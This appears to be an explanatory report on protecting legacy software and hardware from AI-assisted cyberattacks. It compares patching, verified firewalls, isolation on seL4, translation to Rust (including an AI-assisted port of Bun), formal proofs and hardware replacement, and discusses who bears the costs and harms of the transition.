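Connecting old equipment to the internet exposes it to attack by an AI working remotely, and the trend toward such connections is behind ARIA's interest in a verified firewall. Even a thirty-year-old controller is fairly safe from these attacks if no network can reach it. Overall exposure therefore depends heavily on how much equipment is both connected and impossible to patch, which tests of AI models can't measure.

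### Whether AI helps defenders more

Many security researchers think the same AI could leave defenders better off. Developers have the source code and can scan a program before releasing it, so an AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can find it for the developer first. One fix to a popular library can protect millions of people. AI companies can also give defenders access to their models before everyone else.

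Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview, used it to help find 271 flaws in Firefox and has fixed them. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, reported finding hundreds in its own systems. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic has also committed $4 million to a project that helps open-source maintainers handle the reports. OpenAI is giving a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking capabilities first, and plans to give more defenders access later.

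Firefox is close to the best case, though, because it has a paid security team and most copies update themselves. The programmes reach only organisations that apply and qualify, and the maker of a discontinued heart monitor is unlikely to be among them. Even defenders with access may be frustrated, because OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at first.

How exposed a legacy system is to AI-assisted attack probably depends on how well it is maintained. AI should make well-maintained software considerably safer within a few years, but finding more flaws in software that nobody maintains helps only attackers.

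### When the number of open flaws grows

A simple calculation shows how this could develop. Call a flaw open if somebody has found it but nobody has fixed it. Then:

open flaws next month = open flaws now + flaws found − flaws fixed.

The number of known but unfixed flaws grows in any month when people and AIs find more than developers fix. But software contains a limited number of flaws, so each one found leaves fewer to find.

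Suppose a set of programs contains 10,000 hidden flaws, and AI finds 20% of the remaining ones each month. It finds 2,000 in the first month, 1,600 in the second and 1,280 in the third. Suppose also that developers add no new flaws. The outcome depends heavily on how many they can fix:

| Time since the search began | Open flaws if developers fix up to 500 a month | Open flaws if they fix up to 1,000 a month |
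|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3,380 | 1,880 |
| 6 months | 4,379 | 1,379 |
| 9 months | 4,158 | 0 |
| 12 months | 3,313 | 0 |
| 18 months | 820 | 0 |

At the slower rate, the backlog peaks at about 4,400 in the seventh month and takes 20 months to clear. Doubling the rate cuts the peak to about 1,900 and clears the backlog in nine months. In May 2026, with 16 reports for every fix, the backlog in open-source software was clearly still growing.

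An unfixed flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it too. Suppose attackers get an equally good AI six months after defenders, which is within AISI's range for open models. Developers who fix 500 flaws a month would by then have fixed 3,000 of the original 10,000, leaving 7,000 for attackers to find. At 1,000 fixes a month, 4,000 would remain. A head start therefore helps developers much more if they can fix flaws quickly, and funding maintainers may do as much good as a better AI for finding flaws.

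If developers add 600 new flaws a month and fix only 500, the backlog will eventually grow by about 100 a month, however well they dealt with the old code. AI could speed this growth by helping people write more software than anyone can review, or slow it by catching mistakes before release. A proof goes further, because it rules out every flaw in the code that would violate the properties it covers.

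The calculation treats all flaws alike, although one in a power station's controls may matter more than a thousand in a video game. It also assumes that developers can eventually fix everything. If 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws are in devices that nobody can patch, the backlog will settle at about 1,000 instead of 0, and hiring more developers won't reduce it. Those devices will stay vulnerable until somebody replaces them or blocks attackers from reaching them.

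## Ways to replace or shield legacy systems

The owner of a vulnerable old system can fix flaws as they are found, put a barrier around the system, or replace some or all of its code. Keeping more of the old system usually costs less but leaves more flaws.

### Patching

A patch removes one flaw and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. It is the cheapest option, but it doesn't rule out any class of attack, because the system may have other flaws of the same kind.

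Bun, for example, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. If they release it too early, the program may read or overwrite memory that now holds something else, a mistake called use-after-free. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists several such flaws that his team fixed in one release. The team already ran a memory checker on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock, but Sumner still expected to keep fixing the same kinds of bug forever.

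Patches can also be slow to reach users. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes Android's 90-day patch window as the industry standard, whereas Peter Haigh of the NCSC now recommends a window of hours.

### Firewalls and monitors

Suppose an old pump controller crashes whenever it receives a command longer than 64 characters, and nobody can patch it. A verified firewall could let through only commands that the control room has signed and that consist of a pump number followed by a speed between 0 and 1,500 revolutions per minute. The flaw would still be there, but outsiders couldn't reach it over the network. The firewall would also block attacks on flaws nobody has found yet, as long as those attacks require a message that it rejects.

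An attacker who takes over the control room's computer can still sign valid commands, and someone with a USB stick can bypass the firewall. An attacker may also stop legitimate messages from arriving. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a proof that DARPA's quadcopter would ignore every unauthenticated or malformed message and eventually act on every valid one it received. The proof doesn't cover valid messages blocked by jamming.

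A monitor limits what the old system does instead of what it receives. The HACMS engineers wrote one that overrides the flight software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. They proved the monitor correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In a demonstration, malware from a disloyal mechanic or a compromised camera couldn't take the helicopter outside that area. But the monitor wouldn't necessarily prevent a crash inside it.

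Firewalls and monitors take fairly little work to add because engineers can leave most of the old code alone and write a short specification, which helps explain why ARIA favoured a firewall for its first demonstration. The main risk is blocking something legitimate. For example, if the engineers forget a command that operators use only in emergencies, the firewall will reject it when it is needed. A monitor also needs a safe fallback, which some machines don't have.

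### Isolating old code on a verified kernel

HACMS went further with the helicopter's mission computer, which handled the camera and communication with the ground. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* compares the work to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers did most of it, in four steps:

1. They moved all the old software, including its Linux operating system, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security but made the next step possible.
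2. They split the software into separate virtual machines for the camera and the ground-station link, with another component to manage the network. They allowed these parts to exchange only the messages they needed.
3. They rewrote the ground-station link, the cryptography and the mission manager to run directly on seL4 without Linux. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine.
4. They worked out what an attacker could do after taking over each part.

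They expected the camera's virtual machine to have vulnerabilities, since it ran ordinary Linux. An attacker who controlled it could send false data to the mission manager, but the manager checked that data before using it. An attacker who controlled the network component could alter messages, but couldn't forge a command without the encryption keys. The red team's failure to break out of the camera's virtual machine supports this analysis.

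Isolation prevents an attack on one part of a system from spreading to the others. It doesn't remove the flaws in the old code, so an attacker can still disable a vulnerable component, such as a camera. It works only if engineers can separate the dangerous jobs from the exposed ones. If a bank has one program that both reads customers' messages and changes their balances, putting the whole program in a virtual machine will do little to protect the balances.

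*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that engineers can build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. Researchers who helped create seL4 wrote the paper, so they have an interest in the claim. The helicopter's flight tests took place 18 months earlier than DARPA had planned, which provides some independent support.

But Boeing had the source code and engineers who understood it. The hardware must also be able to run the new kernel and virtual machines. Even on the quadcopter, researchers replaced the main chip with a more powerful one in the first six months. The owner of a thirty-year-old pump controller may have neither the code nor a suitable chip.

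### Translating code into a memory-safe language

Memory-safety flaws, such as buffer overflows and use-after-free errors, are common in programs written in C and C++. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects code that could cause use-after-free errors, and Rust programs stop rather than write past the end of a list. Programmers can mark code as `unsafe` when they need to do something the compiler can't check, such as calling an old C library.

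The best evidence for changing programming languages comes from Android. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, as Google adopted Rust. In 2025, they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with about 70% typically across the industry.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. Even allowing for chance with so little data, the rate at which Google has found such flaws in Rust is probably below about one per million lines. A more serious problem is that people have had much longer to look for flaws in the older code.

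Google also found that its engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes written in Rust than changes written in C++, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

Google achieved most of this by writing new code in Rust, not by translating old code. That works well for a product that programmers keep extending, but it doesn't help a program that nobody works on. It also leaves in place old flaws like the 27-year-old one that AI found in OpenBSD.

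DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate the translation of old C code into Rust of the quality that a skilled programmer would write. "The Great Refactor", a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls for using AI to secure 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030, largely by translating it into Rust, at a cost of $100 million, or only $1 a line.

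### What the Bun port achieved

Sumner's experience suggests that $1 a line may be enough for some programs. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. He first spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Bun's common Zig patterns in Rust. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

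At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, so they were less likely to accept the writer's assumptions.

After 11 days, the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. At 31 cents a line, the Great Refactor's 100 million lines would cost $31 million.

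Sumner isn't a neutral source, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. But the port is clearly in use. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new version.

Bun was also unusually well suited to translation. Its creator supervised the work, and its tests make more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the team could run them unchanged on the new version. An abandoned C library may have few tests and no surviving author, and translating it would probably cost more per line or produce a less reliable result.

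Porting Bun to Rust did not prove it correct. Rust's compiler rules out memory-safety flaws only outside `unsafe` code, which makes up about 4% of the new Bun. The tests show only that Bun behaves correctly in the situations they cover. The port passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed.

The compiler also failed to detect a mistake that Claude's reviewers caught before the merge. The new code called a C library to close a connection, then freed the connection's memory while the library was still using it. The Rust compiler couldn't check what the C library would do later, so the old kind of memory flaw returned where the Rust code called the library.

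Even a perfect port doesn't protect against stolen passwords or mistakes in a program's logic. Suppose a bank's old C program calculates a 3% fee in pence by multiplying the payment by 3 and dividing by 100, using 32-bit integers. For a payment of £8 million, the product should be 2,400,000,000, which is too large for a 32-bit integer. On most machines it wraps around to −1,894,967,296, and the bank pays the customer £189,496.72 instead of charging £240,000. A line-by-line translation into Rust would normally do the same, because this isn't a memory error and Rust's release builds also let integers wrap around by default.

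### When the old program is the only specification

Rebuilding a system with proofs can also remove logical flaws, but someone must first specify what the system should do. For most legacy systems, the only complete description is the program itself, including the quirks that users rely on.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust changed how it handled some damaged files. When Bun converted certain files to text, it read two bytes at a time. If a file had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one, but the Rust version crashed. Crashing on a damaged file might be a reasonable design, but users were used to getting their text, so the team restored the old behaviour.

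Copying everything isn't safe either. Bun's Zig code had an error at the end of a list of file names, which the program could reach only after storing about 8.4 million names. Claude copied the error into the Rust version. It also left in place a temporary value that reduced the limit to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of the list. This was much safer than corrupting memory, but the program still crashed for those users.

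In equivalence testing, engineers give the old and new programs the same inputs and compare the results. It is inexpensive, and a company can use recordings of real transactions to cover what its customers actually do. But a year of ordinary payments may not include one large enough to reveal the flaw in the fee calculation. Even if one does appear, the test treats the old program's answer as correct.

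An equivalence proof shows that two programs behave the same on every possible input. Researchers have used such a proof to show that seL4's compiled program matches its C code. For a legacy system, though, an equivalence proof would guarantee that the new program has every logical flaw of the old one.

A failed proof can be more useful than a successful one because it can reveal a bug in the old system. Suppose engineers write a new fee calculation that handles large numbers correctly and try to prove that it always matches the old one. The prover should return a counterexample, such as a payment of £7,158,278.83, the smallest for which the old calculation wraps around. The engineers can then require the new program to match the old one for payments up to £7,158,278.82 and charge 3% on larger payments, and prove that it meets both requirements.

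A prover can find differences between the old program and the new one, but somebody who knows the bank still has to decide which ones matter and which are improvements. The old program also rounds every fee down to a whole penny. If the new one rounds to the nearest penny, its fees may be more accurate but no longer match the bank's accounting software.

Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to write new code and its proof together rather than verify existing code. To verify existing code, experts have to study it to discover what it is supposed to do, and the original programmers didn't make choices that would simplify a proof. The verification of xv6 suggests that AI has weakened the case for this advice, although xv6 is small and its purpose is well understood.

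A full rebuild protects against every attack that would violate the proved properties, as long as the trusted base is sound. Besides paying for the proofs, the owner may have to accept a slower program with fewer features. Fisher and colleagues report that one verified file system ran at about 80% of the speed of the xv6 file system, and that a browser with a verified core was 24% slower than a comparable browser. They don't think proofs inherently make programs slow. Programmers speed up software by adding special cases, each of which needs more proof, so researchers tend to stop when the speed is good enough.

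For these reasons, they recommend verifying only the parts that security depends on. A company could put a firewall in front of its old system now, translate the exposed code next, and rebuild the most important parts with proofs as it learns what those parts need to do.

### Replacing hardware

Developers can copy a finished software fix at almost no cost, but new hardware must be manufactured, delivered and installed, often during a plant shutdown. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro call replacing today's insecure hardware "a much larger project" than replacing the software.

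Suppose a water company has 10,000 controllers that each last 20 years, and their ages are evenly spread. It normally replaces 500 a year, so after five years it would still have 7,500 of the old ones. To replace them all in five years, it would have to buy and install 2,000 a year, four times as many as usual, and throw away thousands that still worked.

Software can shield some old hardware until it is replaced. But if the chip has a flaw like Spectre, a verified kernel can work around it, if at all, only after someone discovers the flaw and adds it to the hardware model.

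Governments have already set deadlines for a comparable change. Most secure internet connections depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. The American standards agency NIST asked researchers for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

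A NIST draft from November 2024 proposed discouraging the most common older methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. In March 2025, the NCSC set out three stages for British organisations. By 2028 they should identify everything that needs to change, by 2031 complete the most important changes, and by 2035 finish the rest. Finishing in 2035 would be 19 years after NIST asked for replacements and 41 years after Shor's discovery.

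Replacing old cryptography should be easier than moving to verified systems, because a few standard methods can take its place almost everywhere, while a hospital's record system, for example, has no standard replacement. But some devices have the old cryptography built permanently into a chip, so owners will have to replace the whole device.

The NCSC's stages would also suit legacy systems, since owners can't shield equipment they don't know they have. But the deadlines would be far too late. Governments set them before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the old cryptographic methods, whereas AI models can already find and exploit flaws in legacy systems.

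### Which system to treat first

Suppose a water company has £6 million to spend on three old systems. Its billing system is easy to attack, but the damage would be limited. The controller that adds chemicals to the water is hard to reach, but an attack on it could be catastrophic. The pumps fall between the two. The figures are invented, and for simplicity each treatment removes 90% of the risk to its system.

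| System and treatment | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Damage | Cost of treatment | Expected loss avoided each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing: translate the exposed code | 40% | £5m | £3m | £1.8m |
| Pumps: add a verified firewall | 10% | £60m | £2m | £5.4m |
| Chemicals: replace the controller | 1% | £300m | £6m | £2.7m |

The expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. For the pumps, this is 10% of £60 million, or £6 million a year, and the firewall would avoid 90% of that.

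The company should start with the pumps, even though billing is the most exposed and the chemical controller could do the most damage. The pump firewall avoids £2.70 of loss a year for each pound spent, compared with 60p for billing and 45p for the chemical controller. The company can then afford to treat billing as well. Together, the two projects cost £5 million and avoid £7.2 million of loss a year.

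This plan treats the systems as separate, but attackers often reach one system through another. Fisher and colleagues describe this in cars, which typically contain 30 to 100 small computers on connected networks. In 2010, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that an attacker who got onto these networks could replace the software on all of those computers. They later got in through the CD player, using a song file that played normally on a PC but contained an attack.

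A proof that the brake software was correct wouldn't have helped the driver of such a car, because the attacker could have replaced that software with a program the proof didn't cover. The brake computer must also reject unauthorised software, whichever part of the car sends it.

Suppose the water company's billing system collects meter readings from the pump network through a connection behind the new firewall. If one in ten attackers who break into billing can go on to reach the pumps, the connection adds a 4% yearly chance of an attack on the pumps, with an expected loss of £2.4 million. The firewall would not stop these attacks, and attackers who found the direct route closed would have more reason to try this one.

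A device that lets meter readings out of the pump network but lets nothing in might cost £200,000. It would avoid £12 of loss a year for each pound spent, so the company should buy it before anything else in the table. Adding the firewall and the billing work would bring the total cost to £5.2 million and the losses avoided to £9.6 million a year.

The order still depends on guesses about how likely each attack is. If the yearly chance of an attack on the chemical controller were 4% instead of 1%, replacing it would avoid £10.8 million in expected losses a year. That is more than the other three projects combined, so the company might spend the whole £6 million on it. But if the new controller took three years to install, the company would avoid no losses until then, while the firewall and the one-way device could be working within months.

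## The hardship the transition could bring and who would bear it

Some people who depend on old equipment will get hurt while its owners wait for replacements. In his first reply to Dickson, in August 2024, Omohundro agreed that the move to provably safe technology "may involve great hardship and loss of life", but added that people had a great opportunity to solve the problems before they became critical.

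He said that older systems would be open to attack during the transition, but he didn't estimate how many people would die or say who they would be. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, he also suggested that social upheaval could lead to war, with data centres and chip factories as likely targets. He said much less about harm from the replacement itself, though a bank that handles a switch to new software badly can hurt its customers even if nobody attacks it.

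### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

The best evidence on deaths comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money to unlock them. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched a database of attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

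Hospitals often turn ambulances away during an attack, which changes the mix of new patients, so the researchers focused on patients already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack. They compared these patients' death rate with that of patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. The first group would normally be sicker, so the researchers made the same comparison at other hospitals and measured how much larger the gap was at the attacked ones.

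The estimated rise in deaths depends on which hospitals are used for comparison. A comparison with hospitals elsewhere in the same state gives about 8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients from an attack, a rise of 21%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. A comparison with hospitals attacked later gives about 12 per 1,000, a rise of 36%. The published abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives only a range of 34 to 38%. That range matches the second comparison, which the working paper had called less suitable because most of the attacks came late in the period.

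McGlave and colleagues found larger effects in the 31 most disruptive attacks and among Black patients. But they found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the people who died may have died within a few weeks even without the attacks. In 2023 they estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over six years. That is a small number for a country the size of the United States, although it excludes most people under 65.

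An attack could kill patients by disrupting their care. In the first week, attacked hospitals received 26% fewer patients by ambulance, and their Medicare income from outpatient scans fell by 44%, presumably because the scanners or the systems for reading the images were down. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

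Neighbouring hospitals have to take the patients whom an attacked hospital turns away. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a study of a month-long attack on four hospitals, during which two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat. AllMind's *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack* reports that at hospitals near an attacked one, cardiac arrest patients' odds of surviving without severe brain damage fell by almost nine-tenths. Few people have a cardiac arrest near any one hospital in a month, so that estimate must be very uncertain. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across all the attacks they studied.

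Omohundro and Goldhaber were more worried about an attack on the power grid. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives some idea of the harm, although investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. More than 50 million people lost power, most for less than a day. Reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including those of a family poisoned by generator fumes. Longer failures in bad weather are much worse. During the winter storm of February 2021, millions of homes in Texas lost electricity, many for days. The state officially counted 246 deaths from the storm, though the storm itself, rather than the loss of power, caused some of them. An attacker could choose the coldest week of the year, and could attack again while engineers were restoring power.

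### When the replacement fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update called for a 21st value from a list that held only 20, so CrowdStrike's program read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers by then, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion and estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of them.

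Researchers in California later detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined, though CrowdStrike disputes their conclusions. Nobody has measured how many patients were harmed.

Omohundro cites the CrowdStrike failure, among other disasters, as an argument for proofs, and a proof of memory safety would have ruled out the error behind it. But the update did so much damage because one supplier could change millions of machines at the same moment. A supplier of verified software could do this too. If the specification were wrong, every machine would fail in the same way, and customers who trusted the proof would have been more likely to install the update without testing it first.

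The British bank TSB had a different kind of failure in April 2018, when it moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer system over a weekend. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, the data arrived safely but the new system began to fail immediately. Customers couldn't get into their accounts or make payments, and criminals used the confusion to steal from about 1,300 of them. Normal service didn't return until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation and put its total cost for 2018 at £330 million.

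An independent review found that TSB's contractor had tested the system's performance in only one of its two data centres. A proof that the banking software was correct wouldn't have revealed that the other data centre wasn't ready. Replacing legacy systems would require thousands of moves like TSB's, many of them at organisations with less money and fewer engineers.

A hospital faces the risk of a failed replacement once, but it faces the risk of attack every year. About 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years that McGlave and colleagues studied, or roughly 0.7% a year. Suppose that moving to a verified system has a 10% chance of going as badly as an attack, and that the new system then removes the risk of attack. At the old rate, it would take 15 years for the risk avoided to equal the risk of moving. If AI made attacks ten times as common, it would take 18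 months. The 10% is invented, but the chance of a bad move will be higher for a hospital that rushes the work than for one that takes its time.

### Equipment that nobody certifies

People could also lose equipment that still works. If a law allowed hospitals to use only devices with a proof of safety, the maker of an old heart monitor might decide that proving it safe would cost more than the remaining sales would bring in. The hospital would then have to buy a new monitor or do without.

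The European Union has already had this problem with ordinary safety certificates. Its 2017 rules on medical devices required manufacturers to get new certificates for products they were already selling. As the May 2024 deadline approached, too few products had the new certificates, and doctors warned of shortages. In 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Legislators choosing between an uncertified device and no device will usually extend the deadline, and they will often be right. But each extension would keep vulnerable equipment in use for longer.

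### Who is least able to move

The cost of verifying a system depends much more on its complexity than on how many people use it. If a firewall for a water system costs £2 million, a company with a million customers can cover this by charging each £2, but a utility with 5,000 customers would have to charge each £400. Small utilities could share a standard design, but only if they have similar equipment.

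They are also likely targets. The Associated Press's *AI-assisted tool helped secure satellite communication system after 2022 Russian hacking* (2026) mentions government warnings that Iranian hackers were attacking American water systems that summer. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their water system inspections. Three states and two associations of water suppliers challenged this in court, partly over the cost to small suppliers. The agency withdrew the instruction seven months after issuing it.

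Small hospitals have the same difficulty. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs the average hospital 0.5 to 1% of its annual income, a large part of the profit for a hospital with a margin of 2 or 3%. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* reports severe disruption at rural hospitals too. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, notes that many of these hospitals were already struggling with few patients and rising costs. Patients in a city can usually go to another emergency department nearby, but in the countryside the next one may be an hour away.

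Poorer countries have to buy most of their equipment from foreign companies and pay for it in foreign currency. Costa Rica is richer than most of them, but it declared a national emergency in May 2022 after ransomware disabled computers at more than two dozen public bodies. The United States later gave it $25 million to improve its defences. Dozens of countries could need such help at once during the transition. If rich countries replace their insecure equipment quickly, much of it will probably end up in poorer countries, where it will be cheap but still vulnerable.

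Volunteers who maintain open-source software have no customers to charge. A company that uses their work could pay for the proofs, but its competitors would benefit too, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

At present, the victims and the organisations that bought the software bear most of the losses. SecureWorld (2024) describes a lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a hospital's failures of care during a ransomware attack contributed to her baby's death. The hospital denied responsibility and settled for an undisclosed sum. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta put its losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at less than $10 million. In 2025 a judge allowed most of Delta's case to go ahead, but few of CrowdStrike's customers could afford such a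 lawsuit.

The European Union is moving more of the cost to suppliers. Under a directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation from a software maker if a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. Volunteers who give software away outside any business are exempt.

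This gives suppliers a reason to verify new products, but it does little about the transition because systems already in use remain under the old rules. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital couldn't recover lost income. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for insecure products, but no such law passed during Biden's presidency.

Liability could also make the transition harder. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits over an old product may stop supporting it, leaving the owner with equipment that nobody will repair. Small hospitals and utilities seem to need public money, because a right to sue a supplier doesn't help them buy a replacement before an attack.

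### The argument for waiting with a plan

Governments and companies could reduce much of this hardship by starting early, but Goldhaber and Omohundro doubt this will happen. They expect demand for secure infrastructure to come only after a serious AI attack, or "warning shot", and want detailed plans and small working examples ready by then.

The satellite company Viasat fits the pattern they describe. Russia disabled thousands of its modems on the day it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Associated Press reports that Viasat has since hardened its network with a tool from Atalanta that combines AI with formal methods. Greg Shannon of the Idaho National Laboratory estimates that DARPA had put more than $2 billion into formal methods over a couple of decades. Viasat could not have bought such a tool without that earlier investment.

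Viasat's head of cyber strategy says the company developed its new capability with Atalanta over the past year, so most of that work began only about three years after the attack. Shannon expects such tools to become standard in "a decade or two". Omohundro's example of voting machines is even less encouraging. In August 2024 he cited a report that hackers had found new flaws in them too late to fix before the election, and added that people had been trying to secure these machines for decades.

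Harm from unverified software can also create demand for remedies other than proof. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the obvious and sensible lesson was to install updates promptly. Hardly anybody concluded that hospitals needed software that had been proven safe.

### What became of the 29% forecast

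The 29% chance that Goldhaber and Omohundro cited came from *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a question on which a few dozen people had bet play money. They were betting on whether a single event would make several major AI organisations, including at least two from a list of six, suddenly put much more effort into alignment, not on whether AI would attack a power grid.

This made it a poor guide to the demand for secure infrastructure. An attack that blacked out a country and persuaded every electricity company to buy verified software would count only if AI labs also changed direction. Because the definition depends on the reaction, it has the flaw Gwern finds in most talk of warning shots, that people end up defining one as whatever event convinces them. The estimate also varied, and at other times it was 16% and 18%.

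It is unclear how the question resolved. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the obvious candidate, and it clearly alarmed people in the industry. Babel's *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни* reports that 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international limits on autonomous AI development. But the statement came from employees, not the companies themselves. Anthropic isn't on the list of six, and the question excludes changes that build up over several smaller incidents. Even if OpenAI's response was sharp enough to count, a second organisation on the list would have had to change course because of the same event.

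OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. This could leave either more or fewer people working on safety.

### Did the 2026 incidents create demand for proofs?

Most politicians asked for other things. According to Sentinel, a team that monitors global risks, House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to account for the incidents, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause. Congress already had a draft AI law before July. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the draft would make the leading AI developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether each company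 was doing enough about catastrophic risks. An auditor could ask for proofs, but the proposal doesn't depend on them.

Interest in verification grew among companies that sell it. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes several start-ups that want to use AI to verify the world's software, and connects their work to the growing threat of AI hacking. One of them, &Truth, has raised $70 million, according to Inc. Russia. Before joining the company, a researcher used AI to complete a verification project on the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar project had previously taken three specialists five months.

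In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic says the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years.

This is far more activity than Goldhaber and Omohundro could cite in 2024. But the incidents may not have caused it, because AI also became much better at mathematics in the same months, and investors would have noticed that anyway. Investment and research are also not the same as demand from hospitals or water companies.

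The incidents may not have been bad enough to test the argument. In the autumn, thezvi's *AI #192* discussed a wave of AI-assisted hacks. He observed that testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important ones, so there had been no major damage, but he expected that luck to run out. He thought people should try to verify software but was "not terribly optimistic".

### Rules written in a hurry

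If a disaster does create the demand, legislators may write the rules in a few weeks, with the last attack in mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines had to fit reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. The people who wrote that requirement were thinking about an attacker in the cabin. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door, which worked as intended, to lock out his captain, then flew into a mountain and killed all 150 people on board. The doors may still have saved more lives than have been lost because of them.

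A bad specification for verified software could last even longer. Once suppliers have built products to meet it and regulators have issued certificates, correcting it means proving everything again. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run Proofcraft and worked on seL4, warn that developers who let AI write specifications may get a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. A government that demanded proofs within a year would push suppliers to let AI write their specifications and would reward those who proved the least.

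The advocates' best answer is that this is a reason to prepare. If legislators act in haste, they will do less damage with a specification that engineers have published and hackers have attacked for several years than with one drafted during a blackout. Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposed library of reusable specifications would help.

Preparation works best for rules that are nearly the same everywhere, such as a rule that a pump must ignore any command the control room hasn't signed. Governments could require such rules soon after an attack with little risk. But writing the specification for a particular hospital's record system takes months of work with the people who use it, and a law that gave the hospital one year to replace the system could cause a failure like TSB's, affecting patients instead of bank customers.
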